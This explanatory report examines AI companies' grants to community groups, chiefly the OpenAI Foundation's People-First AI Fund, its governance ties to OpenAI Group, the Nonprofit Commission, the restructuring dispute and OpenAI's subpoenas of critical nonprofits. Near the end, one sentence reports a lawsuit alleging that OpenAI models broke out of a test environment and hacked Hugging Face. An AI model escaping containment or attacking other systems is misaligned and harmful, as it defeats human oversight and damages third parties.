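# AI Companies' Grants to Civil Society and Community Groups: What They Fund, Who Chooses, and Whether They Pay for Opposition

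## What the grant programs are, and what it means to represent people against a developer

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now fund civil society in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and their affiliated foundations give money to nonprofits, labor unions, newsrooms, arts groups and AI policy organizations. The largest program for community groups is the People-First AI Fund, which the OpenAI Foundation set up in 2025 for small and mid-sized nonprofits.

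Defenders of such grants say they let communities shape a technology that will affect them. Critics say they buy goodwill from groups that might otherwise object. Others accept that the grants may do good but doubt that any company will fund its own opposition. They conclude that people with a grievance against a developer need money the developer does not control.

### How developer money reaches civil society

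A developer can make grants from its own budget or pay into a corporate foundation, a separate legal entity that usually depends on the company for its income and directors. The OpenAI Foundation is an exception because it controls the company. A developer can also pay a labor union or a coalition, for instance to run a joint training program, or give to a 501(c)(4), an advocacy group that US tax law allows to lobby freely. It can also give away software or credits (prepaid use of its models or computers), but recipients can't use these to pay rent or legal bills.

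An announced total that mixes credits with cash overstates what recipients can spend. Tax returns list the two separately. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit listed 22 grants and reported no non-cash assistance for any of them. Cash grants can still help spread a developer's product. One of the 22 was $100,000 to Khan Academy for school districts' use of Khanmigo, its AI tutor built on OpenAI's models.

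### The OpenAI Foundation

A company usually exists first and then creates its foundation, but OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It restructured in October 2025 on terms that critics still dispute. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a legal duty to advance a stated mission as well as its owners' returns).

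According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every member of OpenAI Group's board and can replace them at any time. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company's equity, worth about $130 billion, compared with roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees and other investors. Its control comes from special voting rights, since 26% is not a majority. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, only the Foundation can hire the company's directors, but others can fire them too. The coalition agrees that the Foundation can halt the release of a model.

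The Foundation's directors, who govern the grants, therefore have the formal power to order the company to stop whatever a grantee complains about, but nearly all of them also govern the company. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter was to sit on both boards, including chief executive Sam Altman, and OpenAI promised to move one more director to the Foundation alone within a year. Senior staff have also moved from the company to the Foundation. Observer (2026) reported that Anna Makanju, formerly OpenAI's vice president of global impact, would lead the Foundation's work on AI for civil society and philanthropy.

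The two bodies' finances also rise and fall together. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the more the company succeeds, the more the nonprofit's stake will be worth and the more it will have for philanthropy. Conversely, a lawsuit or statute that took 1% off the value of the Foundation's equity at the end of 2025 would have cost it about $1.4 billion, more than thirty times what it gave away that year. If a grantee hurt the company, the Foundation would lose part of its endowment, whereas an ordinary corporate foundation might lose some future donations.

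OpenAI's nonprofit was small before the restructuring. Its annual expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year the for-profit business began, according to a March 2026 Associated Press story that WTOP ran as *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. In 2024 the nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions, made $7.6 million in grants and ended the year with $14.7 million in assets. Nearly two-thirds of the grant money, $4.9 million, paid for research on "superalignment", OpenAI's term for keeping AI systems more capable than people under human control.

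The 2025 return is very different. The New York Times obtained it and reported its contents on December 1, 2026, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reproduces the main figures. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, a total of about $167 billion. It awarded about $41 million that year to more than 200 organizations, and nearly all of that seems to have come through the People-First AI Fund.

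The OpenAI Foundation's grants in 2025 came to about 0.025% of its year-end assets. US private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year (JawaPos, *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun*, 2026, relaying a Fortune article on Elon Musk's foundation). Five percent of the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. But the foundation is a public charity, and Congress exempted public charities from the payout rule on the premise that they answer to a broad base of supporters.

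The 0.025% figure is correct, but it is a poor measure of generosity in 2025. The Foundation received its conventional equity only in late October. It had started the year with about $14 million on hand and awarded almost three times that amount. To fund grants with its equity, the Foundation has to find a buyer for some of its shares or get cash from the company another way. The value on the tax return is an estimate that changes with each funding round. Late in 2026, OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion after first aiming for $1.4 trillion, according to Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*. A 26% stake is worth $39 billion less at the lower valuation, although nobody has sold a share. The rights to further shares are even less certain, because the warrant OpenAI describes yields additional equity only if the company's share price has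 risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

The Foundation's actions since it became rich are a better guide. In October 2025 it announced a $25 billion commitment, with no time frame, to health research and "AI resilience", its term for protecting society against the risks of AI. In March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reported that by early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The $1 billion is a large increase on $41 million, but still around 0.6% of the assets on the 2025 return. Most of the announced priorities are in medicine and technical safety rather than community groups.

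Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, raised a different objection to judging the Foundation by its grants. He told the Associated Press that people tend to focus on the finances, but that it is equally important whether OpenAI's product serves humanity as its founders envisioned. OpenAI evidently agrees, since its 2024 return lists the free release of an AI model, o1-mini, as one of the nonprofit's accomplishments. His point is fair when judging the Foundation overall, but it matters less to the question of who can afford to challenge a developer, because a group cannot pay an organizer or a lawyer with access to a free model.

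### What US charities may do

Most nonprofits that receive community grants are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. The law leaves them a good deal of room to take part in politics, though their leaders often believe it keeps them out. A charity may sue a company, organize the people it affects, campaign against it in public and file objections with a regulator. It may also lobby, which in tax law means trying to influence legislation, directly or by swaying public opinion on a bill or referendum. It may not take part in a campaign for or against a candidate. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) contrasts this prohibition with the treatment of other exempt groups.

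Federal law limits how much charities can lobby. By default, lobbying may make up "no substantial part" of a charity's activities, a phrase Congress adopted in 1934 without defining it numerically. Since 1976, many public charities have been able to choose a spending limit instead. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, that limit is 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its exempt purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, and smaller shares above that, with total lobbying spending capped at $1 million. A charity that spends $1 million a year on its exempt purposes can therefore spend up to $175,000 on lobbying.

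A charity may spend no more than a quarter of that allowance, or $43,750, on "grassroots" lobbying, which means urging the general public to contact legislators. Appeals to a group's own members count as direct lobbying, according to Alliance for Justice's *Public Charities Can Lobby* (2021), and a charity may spend its whole allowance on them. This rule favors organizations with members. A charity that exceeds its limit owes a 25% tax on the excess, according to Political Law Briefing (2026).

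These limits are seldom the main obstacle for small groups. A charity with a budget of $400,000 could spend $80,000 on lobbying, enough for a full-time organizer in many places, so tax law alone does not explain why such a group stays silent on an AI bill. The cap restricts large charities much more. They reach the $1 million maximum at $17 million in spending, while the companies they oppose face no comparable ceiling. The OpenAI Foundation's limit for 2024 was $538,765, and it reported no lobbying expenditure.

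Advocates who want to lobby on a larger scale often set up a 501(c)(4) alongside their charity. A 501(c)(4) has no dollar limit on lobbying and may play some part in elections, though donors cannot deduct their gifts as charitable contributions. A developer can therefore support a legislative campaign by giving to one, with few constraints on the amount. Corporate foundations have less freedom because they are usually private foundations, which owe a tax on any lobbying expenditure under *26 CFR 1.501(h)-1*. The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so it could pay for lobbying up to its limit.

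### Five questions about representation

A charity may therefore oppose an AI company in most of the ways that matter, but being legally allowed to do so is very different from doing it. Adversarial representation here means speaking for an identifiable group against a party whose interests conflict with the group's, in this case the developer, through means such as lawsuits, bargaining, lobbying or campaigns. Five questions help establish whether a grantee does this.

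1. Does the group speak for identifiable people? The workers at a warehouse or the residents near a data center are identifiable. "Humanity" is too broad, since no one can check whether its supposed representative has its support.
2. Do those people have a say in its positions? They might elect the leaders, vote on demands or withhold their dues. A food bank serves people who usually have no vote on what it says in public.
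3. Does it have means that can impose a cost on a developer? A lawsuit can, and so can a strike, a boycott or a credible campaign for a statute. An invitation to share views with the company's staff cannot, unless the group can do something when the staff ignore them.
4. Has it used those means on AI, against its own funder? Where the OpenAI Foundation made the grant, action against OpenAI Group counts, because the Foundation controls that company and owns part of it.
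5. Can the funder cut it off? The answer depends on how long the grant runs, how much of the group's budget it supplies and who decides on renewal. An unrestricted grant, which the recipient may spend on any part of its charitable work, gives freedom over this year's money and no assurance about next year's. Only arm's-length funding, in which the payer can neither choose nor cut off the recipient, removes the risk.

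Suing a developer while holding its grant is strong evidence that a group is independent. Never having sued proves little, because the group may have had no cause to sue or may have received its first payment only a few months earlier. A funder's power to end a grant exposes the recipient to pressure, but determining whether the recipient has changed its conduct as a result requires other evidence.

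A hypothetical tenants' union has 900 member households in one city. The members elect a committee each spring and vote on its demands. Many local landlords screen applicants with software that runs on a developer's model, and that developer has given the union an unrestricted grant of $150,000, or 30% of its annual budget. The union speaks for identifiable people, who control its positions. Its usual tactic, the rent strike, hurts landlords but doesn't affect the developer. However, it could sue over the screening software or push for a city ordinance against automated screening. If it has fought only over rents and repairs, it has the capacity to represent its members against its funder but has not yet used it. If it backed the ordinance over the developer's objections during the grant period, it has used that capacity. In either case, the developer can decline to renew the grant, and the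 union would then have to lay off staff, though it would survive on dues and other donations.

Suppose the same $150,000 went to a youth orchestra, which spent it on instruments and a second teacher. The orchestra serves 80 identifiable teenagers, and their parents elect its board, but nobody joined to have it speak for them about AI. It could do nothing to a developer beyond causing mild embarrassment, has never opposed one, and would lose the teacher if the grant ended. The grant may be excellent value as music education, but it shouldn't be counted as money for people who want to contest what the developer does. The answers could change if, for example, the parents learned that the developer had trained a music model on recordings of their children's concerts, and the board hired a lawyer. The orchestra would then have begun to represent them against its own funder.

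## The case that the grants let communities shape AI

The OpenAI Foundation's leaders argue that local groups need money to try AI for themselves and will then help decide how their communities use it. The foundation does not present its community grants as money for fighting AI companies. Its leaders trace the grant program to the Nonprofit Commission, an advisory group that OpenAI convened in 2025. The Commission wanted communities to have considerably more power than a say in how they use AI, including some power over OpenAI itself.

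### The Nonprofit Commission

OpenAI (2025) announced the Commission on April 2, during its long effort to restructure. The board had told the company to convene experts who could explain the problems nonprofits find hardest to solve, and who would gather views from people in health, science, education and public services, particularly in California. The experts would have 90 days, and their guiding principle would be that OpenAI's innovation should work for people, "not the other way around".

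Two weeks later OpenAI (2025) named four advisors. Dolores Huerta co-founded the United Farm Workers union and later set up a foundation that trains community organizers. Monica Lozano used to publish *La Opinión*, the largest Spanish-language newspaper in the United States, and had recently run a foundation that helps low-income students get to college. Robert Ross led the California Endowment, a health foundation, for more than two decades. Jack Oliver, a lawyer and investor, had co-chaired the ONE Campaign against poverty and disease. The group's convener, Daniel Zingale, had advised California governors of both parties and been a senior vice president at Ross's endowment.

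OpenAI picked all five members and asked them for advice on philanthropy, but they also advised on who should control the company. Zingale told the Associated Press, in a July 2025 story that Newsday ran, that AI was "too important to entrust to any one sector", including government. He said the members had decided early on to have no contact with Sam Altman, to protect their independence. They did spend a good deal of time with OpenAI's senior researchers.

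The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) delivered its report in July. Over three months it had heard from more than 500 people and 100 organizations, through written requests for input, roundtables and seven community listening sessions. Participants included the Yolo Food Bank, the Episcopal Diocese of Los Angeles, Teamsters Local 350 and AI Now, a research institute that often criticizes large AI companies. OpenAI has since said repeatedly that the consultation represented more than 7 million Americans. That figure is the organizations' combined constituency, nearly all of whom took no part. The Commission acknowledged in its report that some participants doubted the consultation's value.

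Much of the Commission's report is lofty, but some of its proposals are specific. The Commission wanted the nonprofit to pay for "public-interest AI advocacy" so that civil society could "shape, contest, and co-govern" the deployment of AI. It also suggested funding civil-society groups to run adversarial tests on AI systems, and piloting an "AI dividend" in a tribal or rural region where automation had displaced workers. Participants at a Southern California session said OpenAI should not only compensate groups but also help them "meaningfully govern" how it distributes its resources.

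### What OpenAI did with the advice

The Commission's advice was not binding. In a short public reply, OpenAI's directors thanked the Commission and promised to keep listening, but did not specifically accept or reject any of its ten recommendations. OpenAI and the Foundation have since acted on parts of eight of the recommendations.

| Recommendation | Adopted by December 2026? | What happened |
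|---|---|---|
| 1. Adopt a binding charter of mission and values | No sign of it | No charter in the board's reply or the Foundation's 2026 updates |
| 2. Invest in line with the mission and value the nonprofit's assets fairly | Partly | The nonprofit received 26% of the company, on terms that critics dispute |
| 3. Make the nonprofit's governance independent and guarantee its funding | Partly | The nonprofit kept control but shared nearly all its directors with the company |
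| 4. Invest in local organizing, worker power, health, education and other "systems of everyday life" | Partly | Community grants, and larger commitments on jobs and health |
| 5. Launch an emergency fund for civil society, designed with community partners | Partly | A $50 million fund organized around AI |
| 6. Treat public understanding of AI as essential infrastructure | Partly | A separate grant priority in 2025 but not in 2026 |
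| 7. Reform grantmaking, with long-term commitments, human leadership and term limits for staff | Partly | Unrestricted grants, but no term limits in the 2026 updates |
| 8. Run a "civic platform" with anchor grants, innovation labs and open calls | Partly | Open calls in 2025 and 2026 |
| 9. Keep money and staff ready for rapid response | No sign of it | No such reserve in the 2026 updates |
| 10. Build in community feedback, advisory bodies and means of dissent | Partly | Some changes after feedback, but no standing body in the 2026 updates |

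OpenAI went furthest on resources. Its nonprofit reported $23 million in assets for 2023, and two years later it was among the richest charities in the world. The Commission had asked for guaranteed funding from the business, but the nonprofit got shares instead. It's hard to know how much credit the Commission deserves, because OpenAI had said before the report came out that its nonprofit would hold shares in the new corporation. OpenAI was also under pressure from state regulators and a lawsuit by Elon Musk at the time.

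The emergency fund is easier to trace to the Commission, which had asked for fast money to keep community groups alive after other funders withdrew. The day after the Commission's report, OpenAI published *A $50 million fund to build with communities*, in which it said it was "answering the call". It opened applications in September and announced the first awards in December, less than five months after promising the money. By then the fund's purpose had shifted. OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025) listed three areas for grants: AI literacy, community projects that guide the use of AI, and economic opportunity. A youth center that had lost its main donor could apply, but it had to address AI in its application.

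The Foundation has since made larger commitments that overlap with the Commission's priorities. It committed an initial $250 million to study AI's effects on jobs, support workers facing displacement and explore ways to share the economic gains (*OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*, Reuters via NDTV). It also committed $100 million to the Common Health Coalition, which will use AI to help care teams find and treat patients with hepatitis C. The idea for the hepatitis C project probably didn't come from the consultation, because the Commission's report had already described OpenAI staff working with a health system on hepatitis C care in 2025.

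The Commission wanted the nonprofit to be independent, with directors whose highest loyalty was to the public mission, strict rules on conflicts of interest and "insulation from for-profit interference". The nonprofit stayed in charge, and attorneys general still oversee it. The OpenAI Foundation described itself in a 2026 recruitment notice as a separate corporation that "operates independently", but that is hard to reconcile with its board having almost the same members as the company's. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the governance structure alarms nonprofit leaders and watchdogs more than anything else about the Foundation.

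The Foundation did less on participation. In *Committing to communities*, the OpenAI Foundation said it changed the fund's focus areas and eligibility rules for 2026 partly because of feedback from communities, but it didn't describe the feedback. It also opened the fund to some community foundations and other groups that regrant money, which fits the Commission's advice to work through trusted local intermediaries. But the Commission also wanted advisory structures, a public record of how outside input changed the nonprofit's behavior, and built-in ways to dissent. It hoped that after a year an independent author would publish a report card on OpenAI and its peers. The Foundation mentioned none of these when it announced its plans and grants in 2026.

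### Why the Foundation thinks the grants work

The Foundation's reasoning starts from Makanju's claim in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* that organizations providing critical local services have been among the last to adopt or benefit from new technologies. She thinks free access to software isn't enough and that these groups also need sustained funding, technical help and a share in the decisions. Adam Hertzman, a consultant who helped a Pittsburgh nonprofit apply to the fund, offered some support for her claim about late adoption. He told the Associated Press, in a December 2025 story carried by Newsday, that he thought few small and medium nonprofits had heard of the open call.

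Local groups also have knowledge and trust that AI developers lack. Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, called them "uniquely positioned to help people navigate AI-driven change" because they are closest to the communities they serve. A tenant with an eviction notice is more likely to go to a neighborhood legal clinic than to a software company, and the clinic's staff know which forms people often fill out incorrectly.

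A funder could waste that knowledge by telling every clinic what to build. *Supporting nonprofit and community innovation* (2025) says OpenAI makes its grants unrestricted because it wants to support nonprofits' own expertise. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), grantees may use any company's AI products or none. This freedom also responds to a complaint the Commission heard about ordinary philanthropy, that groups must copy their funders' language to get money. But groups get this freedom only after they win a grant. Competitive applicants in 2026 had to show a genuine interest in exploring AI, so a group that wanted to keep AI out of its neighborhood would have had trouble qualifying.

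Groups with local knowledge and money they can spend as they choose can influence how AI enters people's lives. The 2025 fund favored projects in which residents, including young people, helped design the tools and make the decisions. The Foundation's 2026 slogan for this was "access is agency".

### What grantees say

The Three Rivers Young People's Orchestras in Pittsburgh received $90,000 in the first round, equal to 10% of its annual budget. Its executive director, Lindsey Nova, told the Associated Press that she was shocked to be chosen. The orchestra already used ChatGPT as an assistant and for drafting. It proposed to spend the grant on researching two possible apps. One would record rehearsals and add a bookmark whenever the conductor gave a cue, so that students could read what the conductor had said about a passage and listen to the matching clip.

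Nova said AI was "here to stay", so people might as well try to make it "a tool for good". She also said the app could not replace the conductor or the work of learning an instrument. If the orchestra builds it, musicians will have decided what the software does and doesn't do, which is a small but real example of a community shaping its use of AI. But Nova was speaking just after the award, so she could describe only what the orchestra hoped to do with the money.

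Most of the other testimony has the same limitation, and the funder published much of it. In the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, Jared Walker of Dollar For, which helps patients get hospital bills forgiven, said AI had put his group on a path to serve nine times as many patients and eliminate $1 billion in medical debt. The group had eliminated about $150 million so far. David Fajgenbaum of Every Cure, which looks for new uses for approved drugs, said AI could identify the most promising matches between drugs and diseases. Every Cure planned to use its grant to double the number of matches it can evaluate.

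The Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina has the most impressive completed result. It used AI for some of the office work as it helped partner schools double their Medicaid revenue and triple the number of students receiving mental health services. The Foundation reported this on the day it announced the institute's grant, so the work probably came before the money. The result is good evidence that a small nonprofit can benefit a lot from AI, but weaker evidence of what the grants add.

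JustFix, a New York group that received a 2026 grant, comes closest to the Foundation's ideal. It is exploring AI tools that would help renters understand their rent records and respond to eviction cases. Renters, tenant organizers and legal aid lawyers are shaping the work. The tools might give renters some power over their landlords, but none of the grantees covered here described gaining power over an AI company.

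### From using AI to influencing its makers

The argument is weakest where it moves from using AI to having a say over the companies that make it. The word "shape" covers both. A legal aid office can decide whether to use a chatbot for intake and which questions it may answer, but not what data OpenAI trains on, when a model is safe enough to release, or what happens to people whose work a model replaces. In October 2026 the Foundation promised that communities could "engage with and shape" the *use* of AI, which the grants can plausibly deliver. Earlier that year it had said it believed communities should shape AI itself, which is a much larger claim.

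Brandon Nicholson of the Hidden Genius Project, a youth technology nonprofit, told the Commission that if communities could only hope the companies listened, "we've already lost". A participant in the Commission's Inland Empire session said the nonprofit's job was "to shift the center of power".

Defenders of the grants can reply that decisions about how AI is used matter more to most people. A family dealing with an automated benefits system needs the county to buy a better one, or at least to let a human check its decisions, and a trusted local group may be able to win either change. Staff who have worked with AI tools will also argue more convincingly about where the tools fail. Because the money is unrestricted, a grantee that finds a serious problem can spend its grant on a public campaign. In the Commission's view, the right to benefit from AI is strongest when people also have the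 right to critique it.

The Commission cites the American Federation of Teachers as its example of a group influencing a developer. The union worked with OpenAI and others on AI training and guidelines for schools, and insisted that teachers have a say in how companies build the tools. But a national union has members and bargaining experience that a dance company or a food bank doesn't, so its success wouldn't show that a grant can give a small group the same influence.

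The best reply applies only to OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation controls the company, so if the Foundation's directors learned from grantees that a product was hurting people, they could order a fix, which an ordinary charitable funder could not do.

This would give communities power only if the directors heard the complaint and had some obligation to deal with it. The Commission's tenth recommendation was meant to create that obligation through advisory bodies, a record of how public input changed decisions, and formal ways to dissent. Without them, a legal aid office can write to the Foundation about an OpenAI product that gives its clients bad advice, but the directors can ignore the letter.

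## The case that the grants buy goodwill and leave critics unfunded

Some California nonprofits complained about OpenAI to the state's attorney general. They and other critics point out that the company began courting community groups in 2025, when it needed his approval to restructure. The strongest version of their argument is that a $50 million fund was a cheap way to look generous while tens of billions of dollars were at stake, and that it gave OpenAI no reason to answer the people asking whether the public was getting a fair deal. OpenAI subpoenaed several of those people.

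### What the attorneys general had to decide

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit keep shares in the business but give up control of it. The business belonged to the nonprofit, which is a charity, and a charity's directors can't simply hand its property to investors. Attorney General Rob Bonta enforces that rule for charities operating in California. Delaware's attorney general also had to approve the plan because OpenAI had incorporated the nonprofit there, as Fortune explained.

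The organized opposition in California came from a group of foundations, nonprofits and labor organizations that later took the name EyesOnOpenAI. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent in January, the group asked Bonta to go to court to stop the restructuring. It wanted the plan to proceed only if the charity's assets were independently valued first and governance was free of profit-seeking incentives. The signatories argued that a charity must use all its assets for its charitable purpose, whereas the managers of a Delaware public benefit corporation must weigh that purpose against shareholders' financial interests. They concluded that moving the business into such a corporation would break California law even if the managers meant well.

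Their model was how the state treated health insurers in the 1990s. Blue Cross of California moved most of its managed care business to a for-profit subsidiary in 1993, and state officials pressed it to endow two independent foundations with stock and cash worth more than $3 billion. One of those foundations, the California Endowment, signed the letter about OpenAI. Robert Ross, who used to run the endowment, joined OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission less than three months later.

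In a May letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had changed its structure over the years to pursue its mission against competitors focused on private gain (OpenAI, 2025). They also cited ChatGPT's more than 500 million users as evidence that the public was already benefiting.

Bonta could approve the plan without the charities' consent, but OpenAI had good reason to care what they thought. He is an elected official who supervises charities on the public's behalf, and some of the state's best-known foundations were telling him that OpenAI was about to divert public assets. By April more than 50 organizations had signed a petition to him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025). In May OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The coalition takes some credit for this in the Economic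 Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), calling itself "one of the driving forces" behind Bonta's investigation. Meta, Elon Musk and former OpenAI employees were also fighting the plan, so it's hard to say how much the charities achieved on their own.

A great deal of money also depended on the size of the nonprofit's stake. When the restructuring closed, one percentage point of OpenAI's equity was worth about $5 billion, a hundred times the community fund. If warmer relations with charities had reduced the nonprofit's stake even slightly, the company's other owners would have gained more than the fund cost.

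But OpenAI had more direct ways to apply pressure. SFist's *OpenAI Finalizes Restructuring With Nonprofit in Control* (2025) reports that the Wall Street Journal learned in September that OpenAI's executives were seriously considering leaving California. State officials who worry about jobs and tax revenue would probably have cared more about that possible move than about how local charities felt.

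### What the timing can show

| 2025 | OpenAI's outreach and grants | The restructuring and its critics |
|---|---|---|
| January | None yet | California charities ask Bonta to block the plan |
| April | OpenAI announces the Commission on April 2 and names its members on April 15 | More than 50 groups petition Bonta on April 9 |
| May | The Commission gathers views | OpenAI agrees to keep the nonprofit in control |
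| July | The Commission reports, and OpenAI pledges $50 million | The attorneys general are still reviewing the plan |
| August | No awards yet | Critics publish an open letter, and OpenAI subpoenas some of them |
| September–October | The fund takes applications | Both attorneys general accept the plan, and OpenAI completes it on October 28 |
| December | The Foundation awards $40.5 million to 208 groups | The new structure is in place |

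Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, noticed early that OpenAI had named its commissioners just after the petition and had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to secure all of a $40 billion investment round. Chris Lehane, one of OpenAI's senior executives, had promised that the Commission's input would shape the nonprofit "well before the end of 2025". Goldman also suspected that nonprofits might end up buying OpenAI's own tools, but the fund's terms don't require grantees to use OpenAI's products.

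OpenAI had announced the Commission a week before the petition, so the petition can't have prompted it. The January letter or the investigation Bonta had already opened might have.

OpenAI's statements at the time are better evidence than the dates. It answered the petition by telling the Los Angeles Times that it was "doubling down" on the nonprofit's work, and mentioned the new Commission. When it pledged the $50 million in July, it said it was excited about what "our new structure" would allow, although the attorneys general had not yet approved one. OpenAI was evidently using its outreach to defend the restructuring, though it may have started the outreach for other reasons.

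Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, complained in *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit* that the announcement of the Commission did not address the fundamental question of whether the nonprofit would keep legal control. The commissioners addressed it anyway and recommended an independent nonprofit, so they did more than a publicity exercise would have required.

A more innocent explanation also fits the dates. The restructuring was going to give a nearly dormant charity a fortune in shares, so OpenAI had to decide in the same months what the charity would do with it. OpenAI might have convened a panel in April and announced a fund in July whether it was trying to placate charities or plan its philanthropy. To know which, we would need internal records of why it created the fund, or evidence of how it used the fund in its talks with the attorneys general.

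Grant money could not have kept community groups quiet while Bonta was deliberating, because he settled his investigation before any of them won a grant. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that the terms of the settlement left experts and advocates with concerns. A charity that applied in September had a reason to be discreet in October, but nobody has shown that an applicant kept quiet for that reason.

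The giving also continued after OpenAI had its approval. The OpenAI Foundation committed another $50 million to the fund in 2026, though it could have stopped at the amount it had promised. Critics can reply that OpenAI still needed goodwill, since it was planning to sell shares to the public and EyesOnOpenAI was asking Bonta to reopen the deal. They may be right, but a company this size always wants something from some regulator. If any future need for goodwill counts as the motive, no grant could ever be evidence against the theory that the grants buy goodwill.

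California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), so any goodwill the company had with him did not prevent a lawsuit. He alleged that OpenAI had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards before some of them broke out of a test environment in July and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The suit is about public safety rather than charity law, so it can't settle whether goodwill affected the terms he accepted in 2025.

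### Complaints about publicity

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to find where donations do the most good, harshly criticized the OpenAI Foundation's first list of grantees. Larks (2025), in *The OpenAI Foundation has announced its first round of grants*, saw no real criterion except spreading the money over as many politicians' constituencies as possible. Erich Grunewald called the grants the most "PR-optimized" list of donations he had ever seen, though he added that many of the charities do some good. Another user thought the grants belonged in OpenAI's marketing budget.

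These were first impressions, and nobody in the discussion compared the grants with a map of electoral districts. An open call to small nonprofits across the United States, with awards averaging about $195,000, would spread money widely even if the people choosing the recipients had never thought about politics. Spreading the money would also be a poor way to influence two state attorneys general, because a youth center in Ohio has little sway over either of them. It would make more sense for a company worried about Congress.

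One participant offered a more mundane explanation. Several recipients already worked with OpenAI's partners, such as Microsoft, and the list may have reflected which groups had attended OpenAI's nonprofit events and could apply at short notice. That would be a flaw in an open call, but a different one from allocating grants by constituency. Another user objected that global health charities could do at least ten times as much good as most of the recipients, a complaint that applies to nearly all American community philanthropy.

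Philanthropy and nonprofit leaders also criticized the Foundation, but their objections call for different remedies. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the first grants were "an embarrassingly small amount of money". A bigger budget would address his objection. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, a nonprofit in the coalition, called the Foundation a "glorified corporate social responsibility program" whether it spent $50 million or $50 billion. She objects that the company's own directors control the money, and more grants wouldn't change that.

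### The subpoenas

While OpenAI was preparing to give money to some nonprofits, its lawyers were demanding documents from others. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, had sued to stop its restructuring, and OpenAI suspected him of backing some of the nonprofits that opposed it. At least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas, which allow a party in a lawsuit to demand records from outsiders, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

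*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) names Encode, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, had one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston, and had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. On August 4, 2025, it helped organize an open letter, which Encode (2025) publicized, asking OpenAI to be more transparent about the restructuring. Fifteen days later, a process server came to Johnston's door in Oklahoma.

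OpenAI asked the Midas Project for the name of every funder, with dates and amounts, and for all its documents and communications about OpenAI's governance. Johnston said that in practice this meant a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring.

Encode, a three-person policy group, had worked on SB 53, a California law that imposes transparency rules on large AI companies and protects whistleblowers. The blogger Zvi reproduced the nine requests Encode received from OpenAI in *OpenAI #15*. Most concerned Musk, Meta or an attempt to buy OpenAI in February 2025. In three much broader requests, OpenAI asked Encode to identify all its funding sources and hand over everything it had on OpenAI's governance and on SB 53. Lawmakers were still debating the bill when Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received his own subpoena.

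Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas a routine step in litigation. He said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, so OpenAI wanted to know who was paying for it. He said the other groups had also backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that lawyers normally start with broad requests and negotiate them down. Kwon also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only offered "comments for harmonization with other standards", The Decoder reported in *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

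Kwon's defense justifies some of the questions. OpenAI had accused Musk of harassing it, so it could reasonably ask whether he was funding its critics. It's much harder to see why OpenAI needed Encode's documents on a state bill. Michael Page, a former OpenAI employee who had worked with several of the recipients, pointed out that Encode's brief already disclosed its funding and that three of the other groups had filed no brief. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI in a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

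The recipients mostly resisted. Calvin said he objected in writing and never heard back. Kwon said Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to respond to other requests, and that the period for gathering evidence had closed. Neither man mentioned a court order forcing Encode to comply. In August, a judge in the Musk case had expressed concern about how much evidence OpenAI was seeking after the court let it look into Musk's efforts to acquire the company. The judge was commenting on OpenAI's demands in general, not ruling on whether the nonprofits had to answer. OpenAI later beat Musk at trial (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits*, 2026).

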